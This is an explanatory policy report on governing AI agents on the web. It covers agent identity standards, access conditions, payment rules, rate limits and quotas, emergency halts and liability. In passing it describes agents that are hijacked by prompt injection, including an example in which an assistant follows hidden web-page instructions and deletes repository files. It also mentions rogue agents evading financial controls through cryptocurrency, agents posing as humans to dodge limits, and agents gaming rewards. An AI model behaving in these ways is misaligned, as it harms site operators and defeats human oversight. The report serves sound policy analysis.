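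Web Bot Auth would not have solved this problem. Its signatures stop one agent from impersonating another, but a principal can get a new address for very little money. A registry that checks principals could do better if all of a principal's agents share an identifier at any given site. If every agent has its own unrelated pseudonym, the site still cannot tell which of the 1.5 million agents share a principal. Hadfield and colleagues do not specify whether agents would share an identifier, but any limit per principal would need one. An attacker could still pay strangers to register, though each extra identity would then cost money.

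### The state of the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing Web Bot Auth. It approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth* history page. The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval by April 2026 and its operational guidance by August, but the main specification was still a draft in September. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's provider can state the agent's purpose and expected request rate.

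The IETF group's charter covers AI agents that visit websites meant for people, but it leaves out several of the hardest problems: authenticating an agent's user, tracking reputations and detecting bots that don't take part. Even if the group had finished on time, its work would not have let sites identify whom an agent acts for or detect agents that hide.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with agents inside organisations. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how a business might identify its agents, what information an identifier needs and which existing standards apply. NIST wants to adapt standards such as OAuth rather than invent new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Its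 project would also examine how logs could connect an action to the agent that took it and to the person who delegated the authority. This is easier inside a business than between strangers on the web, because a business already knows its staff and controls its own logs. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a conference session on 10 November was due to cover the next steps (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

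Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The 37-page document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will consider when enforcing the law (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence across six themes. One request concerns logs that record an agent's identity and actions and reveal tampering, and another concerns audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. The ICO also asks what developers should tell deployers so that both know their legal roles. Detailed logs help to establish responsibility, but they also create a new store of personal information that the ICO has to protect.

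### Evidence from caller ID

American phone companies already sign calls on a national scale. Scammers used to be able to fake the number on a recipient's screen easily. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the call with a grade, and the recipient's company checks the signature. An A means the caller's company knows its customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The grades don't cover the purpose of the call, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get an A.

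The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large phone companies to adopt the system on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Older equipment cannot carry the signatures, so calls that pass through it arrive unsigned. According to TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, only about 40% of calls arrived with a signature in 2024.

The number of automated calls hardly changed. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, although its figures include welcome calls such as appointment reminders. But complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period. It is unclear how much of the fall, if any, is due to the signatures, because better blocking, action against companies that carried scam calls, and scammers' move to text messages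 may also have contributed.

Attribution can succeed even when signing fails. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them, but Lingo Telecom signed them with an A because it relied on its customer's assurances. Investigators identified the political consultant Steve Kramer as the person behind the calls, relying more on phone companies' records, which they had the power to demand, than on the signature. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

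The FCC can also cut off phone companies that break its rules. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 voice providers from a database of companies that have filed plans to combat illegal calls. Other networks may not accept calls directly from a provider outside that database. Nobody has comparable authority over the companies that sign agents' requests. Cloudflare could refuse a careless signer on behalf of the many sites that use its network, but elsewhere each site would have to decide whose signatures to trust.

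## The case for conditions of access

An agent can be fully traceable and still be easy to hijack. Some people therefore want operators to set access conditions, which are requirements that an agent or its deployer must meet before the operator lets it in. Operators are well placed to do this because every request passes through their servers, so they can refuse one as it arrives, whereas a court acts long after the harm. They also need no new law to do so. Most sites already block some automated visitors, though courts may limit this power, as Amazon found in its case against Perplexity.

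Conditions of access could also change the incentives in Kunreuther and Heal's model. In the earlier example, a party with 100 unprotected neighbours won't pay 100 for protection that is worth only about 27 to it. Suppose a popular marketplace admits only protected parties. A party will then buy protection if access to the marketplace is worth more than about 73 to it, and each new buyer makes protection more valuable to the rest. However, the marketplace must be able to tell who is protected.

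### What operators could ask for

Besides identification, an operator could ask for a human contact to call when an agent malfunctions, for example by placing the same order every four seconds. Logs help establish what happened, and insurance provides money to pay for any damage. Security tests before admission can show how well the agent resists prompt injection, but the results go out of date quickly because the developer may change the model a week later.

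All of these depend on evidence from the deployer or developer, but the operator can enforce narrower permissions without it. For example, a shop is safer if it lets agents send goods only to addresses the customer has used before, even if the developer has lied about the agent.

It would be absurd to ask for all of this from an agent that wants to check a shop's opening hours. Hadfield and colleagues would ask for more than an identifier before actions such as renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. An ordinary online shop might use three tiers:

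| Action | Main risks | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Overload, lost advertising income | None for light use, an identifier for heavy use |
| Placing an order from an existing account | Fraud, purchases the customer didn't want | An identifier, proof of the customer's authority, a log, a spending cap and delivery to known addresses |
| Opening an account | Thousands of fake accounts, followed by fraud | A verified principal, a human contact, a recent security test and, for business accounts, insurance |

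Opening an account should rank above placing an order, even though it may cost nothing. The shop can cancel an order, and the order's price limits the damage. An account allows many later actions, and someone who controls thousands of accounts can mount a Sybil attack.

Some operators ask for much less. Computerworld (2026) reports that since spring 2026, agents have been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and publish software on it. A person must first accept Cloudflare's terms but need not take part after that. This is convenient for programmers, but it also makes it easier for an agent that other sites have banned to return under a new web address.

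### What operators do now

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper from 5 November, lists 14 problems that agents cause. Nearly all of them fall on websites, according to Rijo (*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). For example, a customer disputes a purchase that an agent made, or an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisements. The paper mainly covers agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. A site can identify only the agent, so it may have to block everyone who uses Muse to stop one abusive user. Cloudflare now offers sites a Hashed User ID, a code that lets them act against one account behind a shared agent.

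Cloudflare also argues that sites won't be able to keep blocking agents once most visits come from them. As Rijo points out, the paper gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date by which agents will make up most visits. Cloudflare sells the tools it recommends. The problems are real, but the paper is poor evidence of their size.

Cloudflare's own conditions are modest. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) explains that for a bot to become "Verified", its developer must show that the bot represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and admits verified bots only if the site allows their category. Reading a page for a user and checking out in a shop are separate categories, which makes tiers possible. Lee and Becker also announced that, from 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents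 on pages with advertisements. This default protects advertising income and would block even a very safe agent.

Other operators choose differently. The filtering service of Orange, the French telecoms company, lets bots that collect training data bypass all checks by default but inspects requests from bots that act for users. Cloudflare's new default blocks both kinds of bot on pages with advertisements. Almost 100,000 domains that use the online-store company Commerce.com now offer agents special shopping tools under each merchant's control, according to Cloudflare (2026). A developer who wants an agent to work everywhere has to satisfy all of these rules.

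Google has run into the same difficulty with Google-Agent, the name its hosted agents use when they visit websites for people. In a guide updated on 17 November 2026, Google asks sites to recognise the agent by its name and internet addresses, and by a Web Bot Auth signature where there is one. It wants verified requests to skip the puzzles that keep bots out. Even then, six things may still stop the agent:

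- A broader rule against bots or data centres overrides the site's permission.
- A puzzle appears inside the page, for example when the agent submits a form.
- The permission covers the home page but not searching, adding to a basket or booking.
- Many users share Google's internet addresses, so together they exceed a limit meant for one visitor.
- The site's copy of Google's address list is out of date.
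- A server between Google and the site removes the information that identifies the agent.

Some of these blocks are plainly mistakes. But a shop may have good reason to let an agent read product pages and challenge it at the checkout, as a tiered scheme would. Google's guide explains how sites can confirm that a request comes from Google, but it gives no test results for how well the agent resists hijacking. *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google-Agent generally ignores robots.txt, so a site that doesn't want the agent has to block it.

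A condition of access that applies only to agents that identify themselves gives an advantage to those that don't. Google-Agent identifies itself, but Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots, lists Muse among the well-meaning agents that do not. Banks have the same problem. According to Pachal (2026), in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents*, banks report a growing number of "unauthorized" agents in customers' accounts, but most of these are AI services that customers are using to get into their own accounts.

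### Payments

Card networks are in a stronger position than most websites to set conditions for agents because a card payment cannot go through without them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires an agent to register and pass verification before it can pay. The agent then uses a token in place of the customer's card number. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which approved agents sign their requests to shops. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, so the shop can treat the two differently. Neither scheme detects an agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page as a person would.

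Hadfield and colleagues would go further and restrict agents' access to payment systems in general. They worry that a rogue agent, or one working for a criminal, could build up a fortune before regulators noticed. New payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay, which doesn't prevent this. Hadfield and colleagues suggest compliance checks before an agent can transact, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

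Hadfield and colleagues also raise the main objection to conditions of access. An agent that cannot use a bank may turn to cryptocurrency, where anyone can open a wallet without identification and nobody can reverse a payment. Strict rules could therefore push the most dangerous agents to where authorities have the least control over them. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would help with an agent that starts to misbehave without anyone intending it, but a criminal would give the instruction or use a model without that training.

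The objection is weaker if the conditions also apply where agents spend their money. A rogue agent with plenty of cryptocurrency still needs to rent computers, and a cloud company can ask who is renting them, whatever currency the agent pays in. Some of the market is moving the other way for now, as when Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026 and made identity optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

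### Evidence from bulk email

Email is a test of whether a large operator's conditions change what other firms do. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail starting in February 2024. Google set extra requirements for those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, according to DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*.

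Google and Yahoo required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, in which a sender tells mail services what to do with messages that falsely use its domain name. The sender can ask them to refuse such messages ("reject"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or do nothing special ("none"), and even "none" met the requirement.

In January 2024, the email security company Red Sift found that 33% of listed companies did not yet meet the requirements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Research reveals a third of public companies aren’t prepared* (2024). Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* then counted 2.32 million more adopters between 1 February and 18 December 2024, more than twice the rate in the same period of 2023. At the 2023 rate there would have been fewer than 1.2 million, so the rule plausibly explains at least half of the increase. These adopters were only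 about 3% of the domains that Red Sift tracked, but the rule did not apply to the many domains that send no bulk mail.

The effect on the mail itself was larger. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% and that users received 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures cover the same period, the number of unauthenticated messages fell from about 410 billion to about 140 billion.

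However, most new adopters did only what the rule required. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* found that the vast majority of domains that joined its service in the rush stayed at "none", which does not protect anyone from forged mail. According to DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026*, 30.4% of 5.5 million domains had a DMARC record in February 2026, but only 12.8% used one to ask mail services to act. Lemos's *Google's DMARC Push Pays Off, but Email Security Challenges Remain* reported that many of the same attacks were still reaching people a year after the rule took effect.

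The US government had asked for more in 2017, when it gave federal civilian agencies a year to adopt DMARC and required them to move to "reject". Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). A government can give orders to its own agencies, so Google might not have achieved the same with millions of outside senders. But Google's email rule suggests that operators who ask agents only for identification will get agents that identify themselves and are no harder to hijack.

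Operators may also find agents harder to influence than bulk senders. A company that sends a million newsletters has to comply or lose its readers because it cannot pass them off as private letters, whereas an agent can pretend to be a person. A shop that refuses an agent may also lose a sale, while Gmail loses little when it refuses a suspicious newsletter.

### Gatekeepers that favour their own agents

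Google and Yahoo could impose their rule because so many people use their mailboxes. An operator with that much power can also use conditions of access to hold back competitors. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* describes how an operator could give preferred agents higher rate limits, secretly exempt them from its bot defences, or deliver their messages first. Chan thought it was not yet clear whether this would happen. Amazon has since blocked rival shopping agents while it develops its own. It also has security reasons for blocking them, and outsiders can't easily tell which reasons decided the matter.

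Conditions can also unintentionally favour large developers. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticised Cloudflare for approving only bots and agents with enough traffic and removing them from its list if they became inactive. An agent that one person runs at home would never qualify. Cloudflare has since promised a more open process, but Lee and Becker admit that their system of trust may not work for people who would be at risk if they could be identified.

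Neutral technical standards are a partial remedy. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers support PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents. Cloudflare has also started a coalition to take its work on delegation to standards bodies, though Rijo reports that Cloudflare has not named the members. With a common standard, a small developer could prove the same facts to every site in the same way. But no site would have to act on the proof, so Amazon could verify Perplexity's credentials and still refuse it access.

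A right of appeal would let a developer challenge a refusal of access. The developer would need to know the reason for the refusal and be able to take the case to a reviewer who doesn't work for the operator. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives similar rights to people whose posts or accounts a platform removes, although the outside reviewers' decisions don't bind the platform. An appeal that takes three months may come too late for a start-up. Operators would also be reluctant to explain how they detected a bad agent, because the explanation would help other bad agents avoid detection.

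Chan sees little need yet for governments to provide the infrastructure themselves. Companies already want to build tools that let users control agents and let agents deal with websites, because these make agents more useful. Governments may lack the skills to do better, and people may avoid a state system for fear of surveillance. The one clear exception is that only governments can let agents' credentials draw on official identity documents. Otherwise, Chan would have consumer protection agencies test whether private systems are neutral and work with each other. If the systems fail these tests, governments could bring companies together to write standards, regulate them, or set up a trusted institution to provide the service.

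Chan expects companies to do least about risks that affect everyone at once. One remedy is a circuit breaker that suspends agents' activity in an emergency. US regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock exchanges only after the crash of 1987. Access conditions also give companies little incentive to address shared risks. A shop will try to keep out agents that harm it, but it has little reason to keep out one that behaves well there and spreads malicious instructions elsewhere.

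### Who should have the right to admit an agent?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user can use an agent in their existing account. They compare three answers in an economic model with a user, an agent provider and a platform. Under Platform Control, the platform can refuse any agent. Under User Control, the user decides. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets set requirements but can refuse all others.

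The parties in the model invest first and bargain later, which creates what economists call a hold-up problem. In a much simpler version with invented numbers, suppose a developer must spend 60 to make an agent work well in a shop. The agent is then worth 100 to the developer and its users together. It also has a security flaw that will cost other people 30 unless the developer spends another 10 to fix it.

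| Who decides | What the developer does | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Builds nothing, because the shop could demand half of the 100 once the 60 is spent | 0 |
| The user | Builds the agent but leaves the flaw, because others bear the cost | 100 − 60 − 30 = 10 |
| The platform, but only if the agent fails certification | Builds the agent and fixes the flaw | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 |

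Certification gives the best result here because the certificate costs nothing and is always right. If it cost 20, certification would be no better than leaving the choice to users, and if it cost more than 30, the developer would give up. Certification also does best in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they describe these as illustrative, not as estimates of any real dispute.

The proposed conditions include explicit user permission that can be withdrawn, records that others can audit, respect for rate limits, and no more use of personal data than the task needs. Someone has to judge whether an agent meets them. If the platform does, it can fail a competitor's agent and so regain its veto. The proposal therefore needs an independent certifier with a reason to be strict, the same institution that agent identifiers lack.

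Zhang and Xu think the answer depends on the platform. The case for users is stronger where most of the value comes from the agent and the user's own effort in setting it up, and where users could get round a ban anyway. Platforms have a stronger case where an agent could expose other people's private information, as on a social network. The right would cover only what a user may already do by hand in an existing account, so an agent could use it to place an order but not to open a new account or scrape the site.

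## The case for rate limits, quotas and prices

A website can be overloaded even if every agent that uses it is identified, certified and follows the rules, because every request takes up server time, whoever sends it and for whatever reason. People who worry most about overload therefore want to limit total use directly. The operator can cap the number of requests each user makes in a given time (a rate limit), divide a capped total among users (quotas), or charge for use (a price). None of these requires the operator to find out whether an agent is malicious or just busy.

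Organisations can strain shared infrastructure without meaning any harm, as happened at Maven Central, the main public store of ready-made components for the Java programming language. Sonatype, which runs the store, reported in *Beyond IPs* that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of its bandwidth, and that many of them led back to some of the world's largest organisations. Sonatype doesn't think these organisations are attacking the store. In *Open Is Not Costless*, it attributes much of the pressure to "perfectly respectable organizations" whose automated systems download the same files over and over. The files are free, so these organisations have little reason to keep their own copies.

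Agents could make the problem worse. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that sites plan capacity for human visitors, who get tired and do one thing at a time, whereas agents run all day and do many things at once.

### How a token bucket works

Many rate limits use an algorithm called a token bucket. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the version that Amazon's cloud business applies to customers who manage rented servers through software. For one type of request, which only looks up information, it works like this:

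1. The customer's bucket starts with 100 tokens, the most it can hold.
2. Each request removes one token.
3. AWS adds 20 tokens every second until the bucket is full again.
4. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, AWS refuses it.

The customer can therefore send 100 requests at once but only 20 a second after that. A bucket that holds b tokens and gains r tokens a second allows at most b + rt requests in t seconds, so this customer can send at most 1,300 in the first minute. Allowing bursts suits ordinary software, which tends to be idle for a while and then send many requests at once.

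Software usually retries a refused request. If thousands of agents all retry after exactly one second, they cause another surge, so AWS recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay.

A limit on the number of requests also treats a simple lookup the same as a difficult search. On 21 July 2026 Crossref, which keeps records of academic publications, began setting different limits for different types of request (Crossref, *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). It expected the change to affect only the few users who send large numbers of complex requests from several addresses.

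### Limits per address, agent and principal

An operator must also decide whose bucket each request draws on. It is easiest to assign buckets by internet address, because every request comes from one, but a university may send thousands of students' requests through a single address. Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built a way to give such networks higher limits, according to the entry *api rate limiting* in the foundation's public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator.

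A large company has the opposite advantage because it can spread its requests over many addresses. In April 2026 a Wikimedia engineer proposed counting some bots' requests by address. A colleague objected that a bot from the software company Oracle would get "1000x the limits you grant to a researcher", and the engineer dropped the idea (Wikimedia Phabricator's *rest gateway*).

A limit per agent avoids both problems if the site can recognise each agent. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to do this without revealing which agent is visiting. The agent registers with an organisation that checks whether it meets certain requirements. The agent then gives the site cryptographic proof of registration and receives a credential with a usage limit. The proof contains a code that stays the same if the agent reapplies to that site within a set period, so the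 agent cannot use one registration to collect several credentials there. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an agent can still get several credentials by registering several times if registration is cheap.

A limit per principal closes this loophole, but the site must know which agents belong to the same principal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human being. One existing scheme scans people's irises, and another checks their connections to people it has already verified. Neither would work for a company, because they verify only individual people and a company can set up subsidiaries to get around the limit.

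### Dividing a capped total

A limit on each agent's requests does not cap the total load on a service, because the number of agents can grow. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and allows each agent 100. It can handle 100 agents using their full allowance, but 150 would send 15,000 requests a second and cause it to fail, even though every agent had complied.

Now suppose there are only 100 agents, but one principal runs 50 of them under separate identities. That principal gets 5,000 requests a second, half of the service's capacity.

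Both results change if the operator caps the total at 10,000 and divides it equally among the principals:

| Agents | Limit of 100 per agent | Total of 10,000 divided among principals |
|---|---|---|
| 150 agents, each with a different principal | 15,000 requests, so the service fails | About 67 per principal, so the service copes |
| 100 agents, 50 of them with the same principal | 5,000 for that principal and 100 for each of the other 50 | About 196 for each of the 51 principals |

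The principal with 50 agents now gets about 2% of the capacity, and creating more identities would not increase its share. But if the other principals need only 100 requests each, a strict division leaves nearly half the capacity idle. The operator could lend the spare capacity to the large principal and take it back when the others need it.

Equal shares may not be fair. A hospital would get no more than a hobbyist, and with a million principals, each could send only one request every 100 seconds. Someone has to decide who deserves more, or let principals trade their shares, as some fisheries do with catch quotas. The operator should also leave a margin for error. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* advises customers to treat the service's limits as targets rather than guaranteed ceilings.

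### What limits did in practice

Wikimedia's bandwidth use grew by 50% after January 2024, largely because of bots, according to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. Bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to servers around the world. Bots also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

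This load can slow the site for human readers. After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour (heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*). Wikimedia can usually handle such surges, but constant bot traffic leaves less capacity for them, according to its account in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper.

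Most of the growth came from bots that collect training data for AI models, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *MediaWiki Product Insights/Responsible Reuse*. The growth is therefore better evidence of what automated traffic can do than of what agents are doing now. But an agent that researches an obscure subject for its user puts the same kind of load on the servers.

In March 2026 Wikimedia began to limit requests to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch its data. About a third of API requests were unidentified (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026)). The limit is 500 requests an hour for visitors known only by their IP address and 10,000 for bots that log in. Bots that the volunteer community has approved are exempt, and Wikimedia directs heavy users to a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise.

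The limits soon affected legitimate users. A volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years complained that two editing tools had stopped working. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, replied that the tools should work again if users logged in, but that "we can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers". Another participant on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for Wikimedia's developers, worried that contributors who needed a month of talks to get permission for a small project might ask, "Will it be easier to just not do this task?" It is unclear how much the limits have reduced the load.

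Limits have worked less well against bots that disguise themselves. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, which hosts the Linux operating system's code, described how bots evaded successive restrictions. When kernel.org limited requests from each address, the bots moved to rented cloud servers. When it blocked the name they gave, they chose a generic one. When it blocked whole networks, they switched to home internet addresses, and they now arrive from tens of thousands of addresses.

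Mozilla's *Consolidate Fastly rules for Phabricator* describes the same weakness in per-address limits. Mozilla's engineers considered limiting total requests instead, which would keep the server running. But if bots sent most of the requests, they would also get most of the capacity.

A small project can apply limits only when it needs them. The website of PmWiki, a free program for building wikis, restricts visitors only when its server is busy. Requests from one address must then be at least 0.7 seconds apart, with no more than ten in 20 seconds. Even so, the user gnuzoo (2025) complained in *Too many requests* of being blocked frequently and felt the blocks were undeserved.

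Maven Central has more influence over its heaviest users, because many of them are established businesses that need its files every day. Sonatype starts with short blocks as a warning and lengthens them to as much as 30 days if the overuse continues (Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*). But Sonatype also warns that a customer with reasonable usage may be blocked because of others who share its outgoing IP address, and may have no way to identify them.

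### Congestion charges and pay-per-crawl

A rate limit treats an urgent request and a trivial one alike. A congestion charge rises when the service is busy and falls when it is quiet, so users can decide which requests are worth the price. In the earlier example, 150 agents tried to send 15,000 requests a second. If their principals postpone a third of those requests until the evening to pay less, the service can handle the rest, and the operator doesn't have to judge whose task matters most.

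Charges also make false identities less useful, since a principal with 50 identities pays for the requests of all 50. A free allowance for each account weakens this effect. Wikimedia Enterprise, for example, gives users credits that reset every month, so someone with 50 accounts could collect 50 allowances unless the company noticed.

Package registries such as Maven Central have considered charging their heaviest users. According to *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026), Brian Fox of Sonatype said that major registries handled 10 trillion downloads in the previous year and that 80% of Maven Central's traffic came from the three largest cloud companies. These companies rent servers to customers, so Sonatype may know which cloud a download went to but not which customer to bill.

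Cloudflare has offered a different kind of price, called pay-per-crawl, since July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the site can reply with a price and an error code that means "payment required". The crawler can then repeat the request with a promise to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. The price doesn't vary with the time of day, so it does little to move traffic to quieter hours and mainly serves to pay publishers for their content. A bot can also avoid the charge by passing for a human visitor.

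The main objection to prices is that they favour people with money. A bank would hardly notice a charge of £1 per thousand requests, but the volunteer with 100,000 edits a month would pay £100 a month, at one request per edit. An operator can exempt volunteers and researchers, but it must then identify them and decide who qualifies, which is much of the work that a price was meant to avoid.

### Proof of work

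Servers can also require visitors to use computing time before admitting them. Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, sends a visitor's browser a string of characters. The browser must guess numbers until one, combined with the string, produces a hash (a sort of digital fingerprint) that begins with enough zeros. If the hash must start with four zeros and each digit has 16 possible values, this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 guesses on average. The server can check the answer with a single calculation, and it then admits the browser for several days.

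Unlike older puzzles that try to tell people from machines, this one works even against a very capable agent, because the agent still has to do the calculations. But good hardware can do them quickly. A server that makes 10 million guesses a second would need less than a hundredth of a second, while an old phone that makes 50,000 would need more than a second. Proof of work is therefore most useful against crude bots that can't run the program, or that throw away their pass and have to solve a new puzzle for every page.

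### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market in which every user, rich or poor, would receive the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority in a queue. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One has a deadline and pays 70 to run a task at noon. The other pays 10 to run a task at night and saves 90 for something else. Under the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", the auction is fair if neither user would rather have the other's purchases and remaining credits.

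Equal budgets would still leave some bidders with an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and note that people without agents would need some other way to take part. The credits would also lose much of their purpose if people could sell them freely, because the rich could buy more. Proof of personhood would stop one person from claiming several budgets but would not prevent such sales.

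The same paper suggests "mission economies", in which agents would earn currency by working towards a public goal such as preventing pandemics. Somebody would have to choose the goal and measure progress, and agents might find ways to collect the reward without doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission-oriented policies have not yet succeeded in many of the areas where people have proposed them.

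### Emergency halts

Markets can also become unstable. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played a part, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion. Trading in an important futures contract stopped for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Under current US rules, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

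Reid and colleagues describe how agents could cause similar instability in an ordinary market. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of shopping agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which also raises its price. They suggest circuit breakers that first slow the agents and then, if necessary, stop them. They also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give people and companies time to react.

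One proposal is for operators to keep secret the thresholds at which they stop agents, so that agents can't exploit them. China's experience supports this. In January 2016 it introduced a stock market circuit breaker with public thresholds, then abandoned it within a week after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. But if the threshold is secret, a deployer whose agents have been stopped cannot easily check whether the operator followed its own rules.

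It is also unclear who could order a halt across several platforms. American stock exchanges can halt trading together because they share a regulator, but the marketplaces, registries and cloud services that agents use have no common authority. If only one stops, the agents may carry on elsewhere. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is uncertain what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered one. A mistaken halt could do harm, for example by delaying a hospital's orders for medicine. A government could grant legal protection, but only within its own territory. The platforms could instead agree on an automatic trigger, but an attacker might set it off.

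### Severe harm within the limits

Limits on use do little to stop an agent that causes great harm with few requests. One request can affect many servers, so AWS has a second bucket that counts the servers. For requests to shut servers down permanently, this bucket holds 1,000 tokens and gains 20 a second. A hijacked agent with the right permissions could destroy 1,000 of its owner's servers almost immediately without exceeding the limit. If the owner had 5,000, the rest would take another 200 seconds. AWS chose these limits to keep its own service running, and they work well for that purpose even when a customer loses all its servers.

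A lower limit would give the owner more time to intervene, but it would also slow down a customer who shuts down thousands of servers every evening to save money. Even the lowest limit wouldn't prevent some harms, because an agent can leak a company's entire customer list in one message.

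## The case for liability and insurance

A company that has to pay when its agent leaks a customer list will try harder to prevent leaks. Supporters of liability think it is fair because the firms that profit from agents should not leave other people to bear the costs, and efficient because those firms know better than any regulator how their agents work and what would make them safer.

Liability would also change the incentives in Kunreuther and Heal's model. In the earlier example, a party with 100 unprotected neighbours gains only about 27 from protection that costs 100. But its lack of protection also adds about 217 to its neighbours' combined expected losses, even though most of them would have suffered a loss from somebody else anyway. If the party had to pay for that harm, protection would be worth about 243 to it, so it would buy protection. This assumes that victims can prove who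 harmed them, which is often difficult.

### Who pays under each rule

Suppose a start-up builds an assistant on a large AI company's model. While working for a customer, the assistant reads a malicious web page, follows instructions hidden in it and deletes files from a shared code repository. The repository's operator spends £50,000 restoring the files.

Under negligence, a party pays if it caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care. A rough test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If a confirmation step would have cost the start-up £2,000 and cut the chance of this accident from 10% to 1%, it was worth £4,500, so the start-up was careless to leave it out. Blycha and colleagues argue that the unpredictability of agents would not excuse the start-up, because it is enough that harm of this kind was foreseeable. Some mistakes are simpler, such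 as a configuration error. According to Techdirt, one gave Anthropic's models access to real systems in some of its security tests, although the prompts described everything around them as simulated.

Strict liability applies even to a party that took every reasonable precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the tiger hurts. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for applying the same rule to advanced AI, because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever the developer does. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to run fewer agents, because they must pay even for accidents that happen despite their care. Under negligence, a firm that runs a million careful agents pays nothing for those accidents.

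Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, usually without proof of carelessness.

| Rule | What the repository must prove | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's carelessness caused the loss | The start-up, the AI company or the customer, whichever was careless, or the repository itself if nobody else was |
| Strict liability for deployers | The start-up's agent caused the loss | The start-up |
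| Product liability | A defect in the assistant or the model caused the loss | The start-up, the AI company or both |

If several parties are liable, the law must also decide how much of the damages each one owes. Under joint and several liability, the repository can collect the full £50,000 from any one of them, and that party can then seek contributions from the others. The repository would probably pursue the AI company, which has the most money.

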